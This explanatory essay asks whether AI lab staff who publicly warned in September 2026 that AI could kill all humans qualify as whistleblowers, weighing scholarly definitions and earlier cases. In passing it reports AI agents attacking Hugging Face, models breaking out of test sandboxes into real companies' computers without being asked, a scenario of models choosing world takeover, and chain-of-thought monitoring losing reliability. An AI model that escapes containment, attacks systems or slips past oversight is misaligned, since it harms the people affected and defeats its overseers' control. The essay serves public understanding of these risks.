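# Whether AI lab employees who warn of human extinction are whistleblowers

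## What AI lab staff said in September 2026, and what whistleblower protection is

A whistleblower is someone with inside access to an organisation who discloses wrongdoing or danger there to someone who may be able to act on it. In familiar cases the insider reveals a hidden fact, such as false accounts or a product fault that managers knew about. In September 2026 people began using the word in a more unusual case, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Newspapers and politicians soon called Coxon a whistleblower, and *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, did so in its headline the next day.

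Coxon's posts are an example of an extinction warning, which is a public statement by a current or former AI lab employee that AI could kill all or most humans. Whether such a warning is whistleblowing depends largely on its exact wording, and the wording of the September warnings varied more than the headlines did.

### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon is a 27-year-old Briton who studied mathematics and then worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He posted on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time. (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, has Monday, but the Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, has Tuesday, and so does Coxon's interview with the Wall Street Journal.) NDTV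 and Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* between them quote nearly all of the thread. In order, it made these claims:

1. Coxon had resigned that day, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly." Both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human that can build its own better successors, and "gambling with our lives".
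2. AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire "real power and resources".
3. Those who build AI sincerely think that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and they are not saying so as a marketing stunt. Many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.
4. Many people at OpenAI have not taken the stakes to heart. People at Anthropic have, but they are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.
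5. Entering the "endgame" is a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, the chat software that its staff use. Rushing to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, would take extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.
6. "Warning shots" such as the recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, have made it more feasible for US labs to agree on a slower pace. (OpenAI's own AI agents carried out that attack.) Preventing a global race may still require costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".
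7. Researchers at the labs should ask themselves whether they want to start training a superintelligent system without understanding its mind, and whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions.

Two interviews clarify what Coxon meant by the first post. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. But he said no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down together. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

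That is a significant concession from someone who had just accused the company of gambling with everyone's lives. Coxon was objecting to Anthropic's decision to be in the race at all, and did not point to a skipped test or a broken promise inside the company. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gives a similar reading of the thread, in which Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but never fake.

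### How long Coxon worked at Anthropic

Reports of Coxon's time at Anthropic range from six weeks to three years. The longest figure comes from NDTV, which turned "three years at both companies" into three years at Anthropic alone. The shortest comes from critics such as the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who professed surprise at so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his comment, a reply on X. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), gives four months but also repeats a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July. Both cannot be right, since a July start would mean ten weeks at most.

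The best-supported figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic is four months. He gave Mills that figure and said he left two months short of the six that Anthropic staff must stay before their shares vest. That puts his start in about May 2026. Two other sources are consistent with this. The Journal reported that he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year, and Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that he spent more than two years at OpenAI and about three in total. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, thinks the extinction forecast is absurd and had no motive to exaggerate Coxon's experience.

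Coxon's three years across two labs gave him ample time to learn how colleagues talk, but his four months in pretraining gave him less basis for judging Anthropic's safety research, which was other people's job. Marcus similarly says that Coxon was presumably well placed to describe common thinking at the two companies, but that other parts of the thread were speculation or outside his expertise.

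### What Hubinger, Marks and Benton added

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon the same night, while still working there. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance that this happens within the next decade was more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

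Hubinger also added a caveat, which NDTV printed. He thinks the risk from present models is low, and worries instead about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Nobody had yet built a superintelligence, but Anthropic had already said that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than it expected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and The Next Web both reported the 10 per cent without the caveat, so their readers could easily think Hubinger was talking about the chatbots now on sale.

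Samuel Marks, another current employee, posted a thread that night. He led a team that works on overseeing AI systems. (Nolan calls it the Cognitive Oversight team, while Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* describes him as the lead for scalable oversight.) He began by saying that he was posting in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. He added that researchers cannot yet align such systems reliably, and that their current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also pointed to several recent incidents in which models from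 more than one developer broke out of secure test environments and into the computers of real companies without being asked to.

Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg and other coverage described him as an Anthropic safety researcher, but Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, published on 11 September, that he had left two weeks earlier, before Coxon did. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Two Anthropic employees and one recent former employee therefore backed Coxon in these exchanges.

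In his post, Benton gives a reason for insiders to speak. He writes that an AI company could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing". He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, to report safety incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and to submit to independent assessment. He also says that Hubinger, his former manager, is sincere about the 10 per cent figure and had worked on these problems for almost a decade.

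### Four kinds of claim

These statements mix four kinds of claim, and the same evidence does not support them all.

Most of what the four people wrote describes what their colleagues believe. Coxon described private fear among executives, Marks described concern that rises with seniority, Hubinger wrote "we", and Benton said that many of his former colleagues are terrified. This is something an insider can know that an outsider mostly can't. The four accounts agree, which is decent evidence that the belief is real and widespread at Anthropic. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because Coxon attributes the belief to "the people building AI" in general in the third post of the thread, but says in the fourth that many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes. Sincere belief among a company's staff does not show that the belief is correct.

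Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a personal probability estimate. The Next Web notes that it is neither a company forecast nor a measurement, and that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower. Hubinger's estimate is for "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", or about 2030. paddo's summary merges the two and has Hubinger giving more than 10 per cent for "this decade", which is a much more alarming claim.

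*Statements about the company's plans* are rarer. Hubinger makes the plainest one, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. His statement carries particular weight because he leads that work. Coxon claims that the company means to reach superintelligence first because it trusts nobody else. Claims like these come closest to what people ordinarily expect a whistleblower to reveal, and someone with access to Anthropic's documents and meetings could check them.

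The remaining claims are *accusations of irresponsibility*, which Coxon made most directly and against both companies. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but defended Anthropic's effort. Marks attributed the companies' conduct to the pressures on them. Benton's position is somewhere in between. He writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", and adds that this is not about any one firm. Such accusations are judgements, since two people could accept every fact in Coxon's thread and still disagree about whether Anthropic is behaving irresponsibly, depending on what they think would happen if it stopped.

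Axios called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". That is a fair description of the probabilities, but a survey could test the reports of what staff believe, and an auditor could check the statement about the plan.

### How a protection law works

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason, or for none, so a worker who reports that the company is hiding a danger risks being dismissed for it. A whistleblower-protection law removes some of that risk by making it unlawful to dismiss a worker for making a report the law covers.

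Suppose that an engineer at an AI company discovers that managers deleted the results of a failed safety test before sending a report to a regulator. The engineer tells the regulator. The law then asks whether this report meets its conditions, which usually concern

- who made it (an employee, and under some laws a contractor or a former employee);
- what it was about (a breach of the law, and under some statutes also a serious danger);
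- what the person believed;
- who received it (the employer, a public authority or, less often, the press).

Lawyers call a report that passes a protected disclosure.

The condition about belief does not require the engineer to be right. If the managers had moved the results to another server rather than deleting them, the law would normally still protect the engineer, so long as a reasonable person who knew the same facts would have drawn the same conclusion. This standard, called reasonable belief, matters a great deal for warnings about the future because nobody can prove a catastrophe before it happens.

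Suppose the company finds out and dismisses the engineer. Dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other punishment for a disclosure is retaliation. The engineer can complain to a government agency or go to court, and has to show that the report played a part in the dismissal. The company may reply that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, for example for missing deadlines. If the engineer wins, they typically get their job and lost wages back, and sometimes further compensation.

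Coxon resigned rather than being dismissed, and he lost his unvested shares because he chose to leave. Hubinger and Marks were still in their jobs when Nolan wrote about them the next day, and Benton had left before any of this began. With no punishment to remedy, the September posts gave courts no reason to decide whether they were protected disclosures.

A protection law determines whether an employer may punish someone for speaking up, not whether that person is a whistleblower. If a statute covers only reports to a regulator, an employee who gives a newspaper proof of fraud may have no protection under it, though hardly anyone would deny that the employee is a whistleblower. A warehouse worker who tells a supervisor that a fire door won't open may have full legal protection against dismissal, but few people would call that worker a whistleblower. Whether a statute would have covered Coxon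 therefore doesn't settle whether he is a whistleblower. The statutes are still useful evidence, because the legislators who drafted them had to decide which warnings deserve protection.

Whistleblowing has four working elements, and each is hard to apply here. The first is *opposition to the employer*. Coxon plainly opposed Anthropic, but Hubinger endorsed the warning while defending the company, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said within the week that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The second is *new information*. A disclosure has to tell people something they did not already know, but AI companies had been talking publicly about these dangers for years. The third is *a wrong or danger*. The danger here would come from systems that do not exist yet, and none of the four people accused the companies that would build them of breaking a law. The fourth is *a recipient*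 who may be able to act. Coxon wrote to everyone on X, where Mills counted more than 115 million views by the next evening, but the only readers Coxon addressed directly were other researchers at the labs.

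## How scholars define whistleblowing, and whether it requires opposing the employer

Scholars have no agreed definition of whistleblowing. Hersh (2002), in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, reviewed the literature and found that most definitions cover immoral as well as illegal conduct. Scholars disagree about whether the person who speaks has to belong to the organisation, whether motive matters, and whether internal reports count.

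These disputes affect how the September warnings are classified. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks gave the public much the same warning, but only Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. If whistleblowing requires an accusation against the employer, Hubinger and Marks may not be whistleblowers.

### The main definitions

Researchers most often use the definition that the management scholars Near and Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). Under this definition, current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. Vandekerckhove still used it in *Whistleblowing and Information Ethics* (2020).

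Near and Miceli add that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. If Coxon, a pretraining researcher, and Amodei, a chief executive, had posted identical warnings, only Coxon could have been blowing the whistle, because Amodei has the authority to order a change of course.

Near and Miceli's definition is broad in most other respects. A whistleblower may stay anonymous, may leave the organisation before speaking, and may hold a job, such as internal auditor, that requires reporting. The report can go to someone inside or outside the organisation. Near and Miceli knew that other scholars counted only outside reports, but thought that nobody had yet done the research to show that inside reports work differently.

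The difficult word in their definition is "illegitimate". They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea that an organisation has authority to do only what its members and society accept as appropriate. Their example is a rule at some firms that employees had to buy the firm's products, which stopped being legitimate when employees stopped accepting it. An employee who reports something they believe is outside the organisation's authority is blowing the whistle, while one who accepts that the organisation may do it and only suggests doing it better is expressing some other kind of dissent.

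Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a much narrower definition. His whistleblower deliberately discloses non-trivial wrongdoing, on the record, to an outside body that can correct it, and is under no obligation to do so. This excludes an auditor who reports a fraud because the job requires it and a nurse who tells only the hospital's managers.

Jubb calls whistleblowing "a dissenting act of public accusation" and thinks it necessarily involves disloyalty. He means that the insider faces a conflict of loyalties, because the information is confidential or belongs to the organisation, and discloses it anyway. Motive is irrelevant to his definition, so someone who exposes a fraud to get back at a manager is as much a whistleblower as someone who acts from conscience.

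The philosopher Sissela Bok had also treated conflict as central to whistleblowing. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), she described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within their own organisation about neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Her account has three elements: open dissent from the people in charge, breach of loyalty to colleagues, and an accusation that somebody is responsible for the threat. Because it includes neglect, her definition can cover warnings about a danger that a company has failed to address, even if the company has hidden nothing.

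Conflict with the employer matters less in more recent work by the political philosophers Ceva and Bocchiola. *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) describes two ways to justify a member's exposure of corruption, fraud or abuse of power in an organisation. One treats the exposure as an extraordinary act of conscience, in which an individual accuses the organisation. The other treats it as an ordinary duty, part of how an organisation's members answer for its conduct and correct its mistakes.

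In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola argue that individual dissent can be praiseworthy but never obligatory, and that whistleblowing should be a duty built into an organisation's ordinary practices. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, they derive this duty from the responsibilities of holding an office. On their account, a whistleblower who fulfils this duty helps the institution work as it should and may be its most loyal member. Jubb would not count many of these people as whistleblowers, because he requires the disclosure to be freely chosen and made to an outside recipient.

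Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing* is mainly about government secrets, such as the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed, but it begins with a broad definition. The definition includes disclosures from private companies and disclosures of misconduct that is only a "potential danger to the public interest", so the harm need not have happened yet. But it still requires professional misconduct or a violation of democratic procedures, and a dangerous technology is not in itself either of those.

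### When whistleblowing is permitted, and when it is a duty

Someone can be a whistleblower and still have been wrong to speak, so philosophers debate separately when whistleblowing is justified. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, explains that they often treat it as wrong unless something justifies it. Yet whistleblowers suffer so much for speaking that doing so may also go beyond what anyone is obliged to do.

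The best-known test comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who had in mind engineers and other workers who know that a company's product is unsafe. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it. A worker may go public if

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the worker has told their superiors about the concern;
3. the worker got no satisfaction from them and has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

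Going public becomes a duty only if, in addition,

4. the worker has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the worker is right and the company's policy is wrong;
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

If Coxon's forecast is even roughly right, he easily meets the condition about harm. But his thread mentions no earlier complaint to managers or to Anthropic's board, so he may not have met the conditions about internal channels, and by De George's rule he may have gone public too soon.

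But it is hard to see what an internal complaint would have achieved when the head of alignment science already held the same view of the danger and the chief executive largely agreed. Bok also regards whistleblowing as a last resort but allows for cases like this. In a passage that Kumar and Santoro quote, she accepts that a whistleblower may skip other routes when they do not apply to the problem, when time is short, or when the institution would silence the person who tried them.

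None of the September warnings comes close to meeting De George's test for when whistleblowing is a duty. A personal estimate of 10 per cent is not documented evidence, and nobody could show in advance that a thread on X would prevent a catastrophe.

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, thinks the standard theory does not fit what is known about real whistleblowers. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, who testified before the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster. Boisjoly is one of the classic whistleblowers, yet his testimony could not prevent the harm because the seven astronauts were already dead.

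Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. In a passage reproduced in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, he writes that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". On this theory, people whose work contributes to a wrong should disclose it if that would end their complicity, even if the disclosure prevents no harm. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the Challenger case.

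The complicity theory fits an AI lab fairly well. A pretraining researcher makes models more capable, so if the race to superintelligence is wrong, Coxon contributed to it directly for three years. But he had ended his part in the work by resigning before he posted, so the theory applies more strongly to the people who stayed. Hubinger and Marks could answer that they are not contributing to the wrong because their research makes AI safer. That answer depends on whether safety research reduces the danger more than it helps the company keep going, which people inside the labs also disagree about.

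Kumar and Santoro require that the whistleblower not disclose anything they know to be false or lack adequate evidence for, that they act with the right kind of intent, and that they address a matter of public interest. Kumar and Santoro judge intent by whether the whistleblower expects to lose more than they gain. If so, mixed or even blameworthy motives are acceptable. Coxon gave up his unvested shares, which suggests that he would meet this condition, although he also gained a very large audience.

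Only part of his thread could meet their evidence condition. His report of what colleagues believe could pass a fact-check, and Hubinger, Marks and Benton all backed it. No documents establish the forecast that AI could kill everyone by about 2030, so that claim could not pass.

### Leaking, internal dissent, resignation and advocacy

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, is a clear example of a whistleblower. She gave regulators and reporters internal documents which, she said, showed that the company knew about harms it was playing down in public. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* names Haugen among the sources of major technology stories, and notes that companies sometimes dispute whether such a person is a whistleblower or merely a disgruntled employee.

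*Leaking* is the unauthorised disclosure of confidential information for any purpose. In 2003 officials in the Bush administration told reporters that Valerie Plame worked for the CIA. They disclosed a secret without exposing any wrongdoing, so they were leakers and not whistleblowers. Kumar and Santoro point out that a leak may benefit outsiders at the public's expense.

*Internal dissent* is disagreement that stays within the organisation's own decision-making. On the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly told the people with authority over it that launching would be a bad decision, because cold weather could stop the booster seals from working. Raising this concern was part of his job as an engineer. His testimony after the disaster was not internal dissent, because he told an outside investigation how those people had overruled the engineers.

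*Resignation in protest* expresses disagreement by leaving. Cyrus Vance resigned as US secretary of state in 1980 because he opposed the military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, but he did not accuse the government of concealing anything or exceeding its authority. Near and Miceli, using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, call resignation "exit" and whistleblowing "voice".

*Expert advocacy* draws on knowledge of a subject and does not require inside access to an organisation. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures against nuclear weapons tests in the 1950s. He was a university professor who understood what radioactive fallout does to people, and he did not work for the weapons programme.

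De Maria adds in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* that people blow the whistle alone but protest as a group, as in a march or a work stoppage. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks posted on the same night and made overlapping claims, but each wrote separately and with different caveats, so they look more like individuals who corroborated one another than like a group of protesters. An open letter with many signatures would be harder to classify.

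Coxon did several of these things in quick succession. He resigned in protest, then used his thread to accuse two named companies of acting irresponsibly and to report what their staff say in private, which may count as whistleblowing. In the last two posts he argued that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary and urged other researchers to think about their position. Those posts are advocacy, and an outside expert could have written most of them, so the question of whether Coxon blew the whistle applies much more to the first five.

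### Whether someone can blow the whistle on what the employer admits

Bok and Jubb think a whistleblower must make an accusation. Amodei's partial agreement with Coxon is a problem for that view, because it is strange to accuse a company of something its chief executive accepts.

There is a good argument for keeping the accusation in the definition. Unlike a general warning, an accusation gives the people who hear it something to do, because they can find out whether the accused did what the whistleblower alleges and then make them stop. Suppose an employee of a cigarette company tells a newspaper that smoking kills. The statement is true and important, but the company prints the same warning on its packets, and the employee has not accused it of anything. If this were whistleblowing, a talk by an AI company's own staff on the risks in its latest safety report would be too, and the word would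 hardly distinguish whistleblowers from other employees who discuss risks.

But an employer can admit a danger without admitting wrongdoing. A factory owner might tell the town that the boiler could explode, yet keep it running because rival factories run theirs. A worker who then says publicly that the boiler must be shut down agrees with the owner about the risk, but still accuses the owner of wrongly exposing the town to it. The owner's openness is no defence. If anything, it makes the owner's position worse, because the owner can't claim not to have known about the danger.

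Near and Miceli's example of the firms that made employees buy their products supports the same point. The employees had to obey this rule, so they knew about it. It became illegitimate when people stopped accepting it, not when somebody discovered it.

Anthropic is in much the same position as the factory owner. Amodei and Coxon largely agree about how dangerous the technology could be, but disagree about whether a company that believes this may go on building it. The company's defenders argue that if it stopped, less careful developers would build the technology first. That may be a good justification, but the company needs one only because there is a charge to answer. Coxon therefore still opposes his employer, even though they largely agree about the risk.

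This satisfies only the element of opposition. The worker who repeats the owner's announcement and adds that it is wrong to carry on has accused the owner but disclosed nothing. To be a whistleblower, the worker would also have to reveal information from inside the factory that the town did not have.

Kumar and Santoro summarise a long disagreement about whether an accusation has to be disloyal. Norman Bowie holds that employees owe their organisation some loyalty, and that whistleblowing breaches it even when the breach is justified. Ronald Duska denies that anyone owes loyalty to a company. Robert Larmer holds that whistleblowing and loyalty are compatible. Wim Vandekerckhove and Ronald Commers reconcile the two by directing the loyalty at the organisation's stated vision and objectives.

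The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how subjects who despaired of a corrupt king distinguished loyalty to the kingship from loyalty to the king, partly to avoid charges of treason. An Anthropic employee could reason similarly. The company presents itself as existing to make powerful AI safe, so an employee who thinks it is increasing the danger can oppose its conduct out of loyalty to that purpose.

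It is therefore better to require that a whistleblower oppose a practice, by claiming that the organisation is doing something it should not do. The whistleblower need not be hostile to the organisation or want to leave it. Jubb's stricter requirement would exclude many people whom nearly everyone else calls whistleblowers, including auditors who report fraud because it is their job.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks under two definitions

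Near and Miceli's definition is among the broadest and Jubb's is among the narrowest, so comparing them shows how much the choice of definition affects who counts as a whistleblower. The verdicts below assume that some readers of X were able to act.

| | Near and Miceli | Jubb |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Qualifies: a former member who thinks that no private company should take this gamble | Probably qualifies: he freely and publicly accuses two named companies, though it is unclear how much of what he disclosed was confidential |
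| Hubinger | Doubtful: a current member who reports that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but does not call its conduct wrong | Does not qualify: he defends his employer |
| Marks | Arguable: a current member who reports that companies carry on despite fearing extinction, and leaves readers to judge them | Does not qualify: he accuses no particular organisation |

Coxon fits Near and Miceli's definition well because of one line in his thread, where he wrote that nobody should launch the "endgame" from a private company's Slack. That is almost exactly a claim about legitimacy in Weber's sense, since he is denying that a private company has the authority to make that decision. If he had written only that Anthropic should spend more on safety research, he would have been suggesting an improvement, which Near and Miceli would have classed as a different form of dissent.

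He fits Jubb's definition least well on confidentiality. He did not publish any documents, and the information most likely to count as confidential is his report that executives and senior researchers express fear in private and choose calmer words for the press. His colleagues presumably did not expect him to broadcast those conversations, but private remarks are very different from the commercial secrets that a company can claim to own.

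Hubinger's statement about the missing plan is probably the most damaging specific claim anyone made that night. Yet he is the least likely of the three to count as a whistleblower, because he did not treat the lack of a plan as misconduct. Near and Miceli write that illegitimacy is in the eye of the whistleblower, and Hubinger apparently does not see the lack of a plan as illegitimate.

If he had also said that a company without a plan should not continue, he would have qualified as a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition and possibly under Jubb's, although the public would have learned no new fact about Anthropic. People who care mainly about what the public learns may reasonably find this a poor way to sort disclosures. But it follows ordinary usage, because a company's head of safety who says that a problem remains unsolved is usually just describing the job.

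Marks falls somewhere between the two. Many readers will conclude from his thread that the companies are wrong to carry on, but he did not say so himself. He also wrote about AI developers in general, as Benton did when criticising the effect of competition on safety. An accusation against a whole industry does not fit well with Jubb's requirement of an accusation against an organisation, because each company can say that the others are the problem.

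### How the warnings compare with thirty earlier cases

Definitions of whistleblowing can fail to match how whistleblowers actually behave, which was Davis' complaint about the standard theory. Beri and Baker (2026) provide some evidence about that behavior in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They wanted to help governments design an office to receive reports from AI company staff, and found few empirical studies of whistleblowers to draw on.

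They drew 30 cases at random from those dated 1970 or later on two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each one, they spent 90 minutes to three hours reading interviews, press reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the steps the person took. Where the sources left gaps, they gave a range instead of a single figure.

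The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated man in his mid-forties, in a mid-level or executive job at a large organisation. At least 27 of the 30 were insiders. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing, followed by safety violations. In four cases out of five, the wrongdoing was still going on when the person reported it. At least 26 people appeared to have a moral motive, though often mixed with others, and at least ten also bore a grudge.

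Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organisation and half first told someone outside it, but at least 25 ended up reporting outside it. Transformer's article describes a similar pattern among sources, who usually raised a concern informally more than once, then tried an official channel before approaching the media.

Employers or others retaliated against between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers. At least six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Only four are known to have sought anonymity.

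The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports eventually succeeded. It is small, mostly American and biased towards famous cases, which probably explains why so few sought anonymity. It also depends on whom the compilers of the two lists considered whistleblowers. It includes Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who exposed pollution by a Californian utility. Neither worked for the organisation they exposed, so Near and Miceli would not count them. The study therefore describes people who are publicly regarded as whistleblowers and cannot establish whether they should be.

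With that caution, the September speakers were similar to the people in the sample. All three had inside access and put their names to what they wrote. Hubinger and Marks spoke while still employed, as at least 23 of the 30 did. Coxon spoke on the day he left, after only about four months at Anthropic, and at 27 he was much younger than most of the sample.

Their actions fit the sample less well. Whistleblowers usually report internally before they go outside, but Coxon's first known disclosure was public, and his thread gives no sign of an earlier internal report. Anthropic had not punished Hubinger or Marks by the next day, though one day is too short to prove much.

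Coxon differs most from the earlier whistleblowers in what he disclosed. At least 27 of them knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, such as a large fraud, and an investigator could look for it. Coxon knew that Anthropic was trying to build superintelligence and that people there were afraid of it. No one knew whether the result would be a catastrophe, and his accusation that the company was acting irresponsibly depends largely on that unknown.

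Beri and Baker judged that between 20 and 33 per cent of their whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. That is far fewer than one would expect if Davis' theory means that most whistleblowers are deeply involved in what they reveal. But Davis may mean a looser kind of involvement, such as working on the same project. In that sense, Coxon was more involved than most of the 30 whistleblowers, because he had spent three years training the kind of model he was warning about.

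## What the warnings added to what the companies had already said

Coxon opposed his employer, but he may not have told the public anything new. By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had been saying publicly for more than three years that AI might kill everyone. Huamani reported that Coxon's resignation echoed concerns that people inside and outside the industry had already raised. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* attributes the week's excitement to the size of the audience and the seniority of the people who agreed, "rather than the argument itself".

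That is mostly right about the argument, but the September posts also contained several smaller claims about what happens inside the companies, some of which had no obvious precedent.

### What the companies had said before 8 September

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did many of their employees. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, counts hundreds of AI figures among the signatories. The statement gives no probability or date, so even someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could have signed it. Still, after May 2023 nobody could reveal that these chief executives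 took extinction seriously, because they had already said so publicly.

Amodei has also given a number, which *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a 10 to 25 per cent probability that AI destroys humanity. But when Amodei gave the figure on a podcast in 2023, he was talking about the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, whether a model caused it or people misused one. That might include a war that AI helped to start, even if most people survived it. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is for the death of all humans within a decade, so the two estimates are less alike than Nolan's description suggests, and Hubinger may well be the more pessimistic.

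Amodei (2026) made the fullest statement in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million inhabitants, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that it would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and described ways a model might come to make that choice. For example, it might pick up ideas about rebellion from science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals.

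He also described recursive self-improvement in some detail. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next generation of models, and he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Coxon's accusation that the labs are racing towards self-improving AI therefore rests on something Anthropic's chief executive had published more than seven months earlier.

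The essay is more hopeful than Coxon's thread. Amodei rejected the idea that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and wrote that "our odds are good" if people act decisively. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, which suggests that the warnings were already familiar.

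Anthropic's formal risk reports are much calmer. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, meaning that one of its models might act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR has since questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk is low. Hubinger also thinks the risk from present models is low, but someone who read only the risk reports would have had little idea how worried he was about future models.

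OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, just before Coxon's contribution. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he described modern AI as "grown more than designed" and said OpenAI does not fully understand it. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also conceded that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models, reading the reasoning they write down as they work, was becoming less reliable.

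*An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a summary published the next day, adds that Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results, and thought nobody was prepared for it. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) notes that on the same day OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. So two days before Coxon posted, anyone could read on OpenAI's website that the problem was unsolved and that the work was speeding up.

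Some people thought the companies were saying too much. In August critics had accused Amodei of feeding a public backlash by talking about concentrated power and mass job losses. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports his reply. This is an odd background for a disclosure, since whistleblowers do not usually come from companies whose chief executives are criticized for being too alarming.

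### How Anthropic and Amodei responded

In reply to Coxon, Anthropic claimed there was nothing to disclose. Its spokesperson said the company had "always been transparent" about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. The spokesperson also cited its safety tests and its responsible scaling policy, which is meant to set out when the company will slow development or strengthen safeguards.

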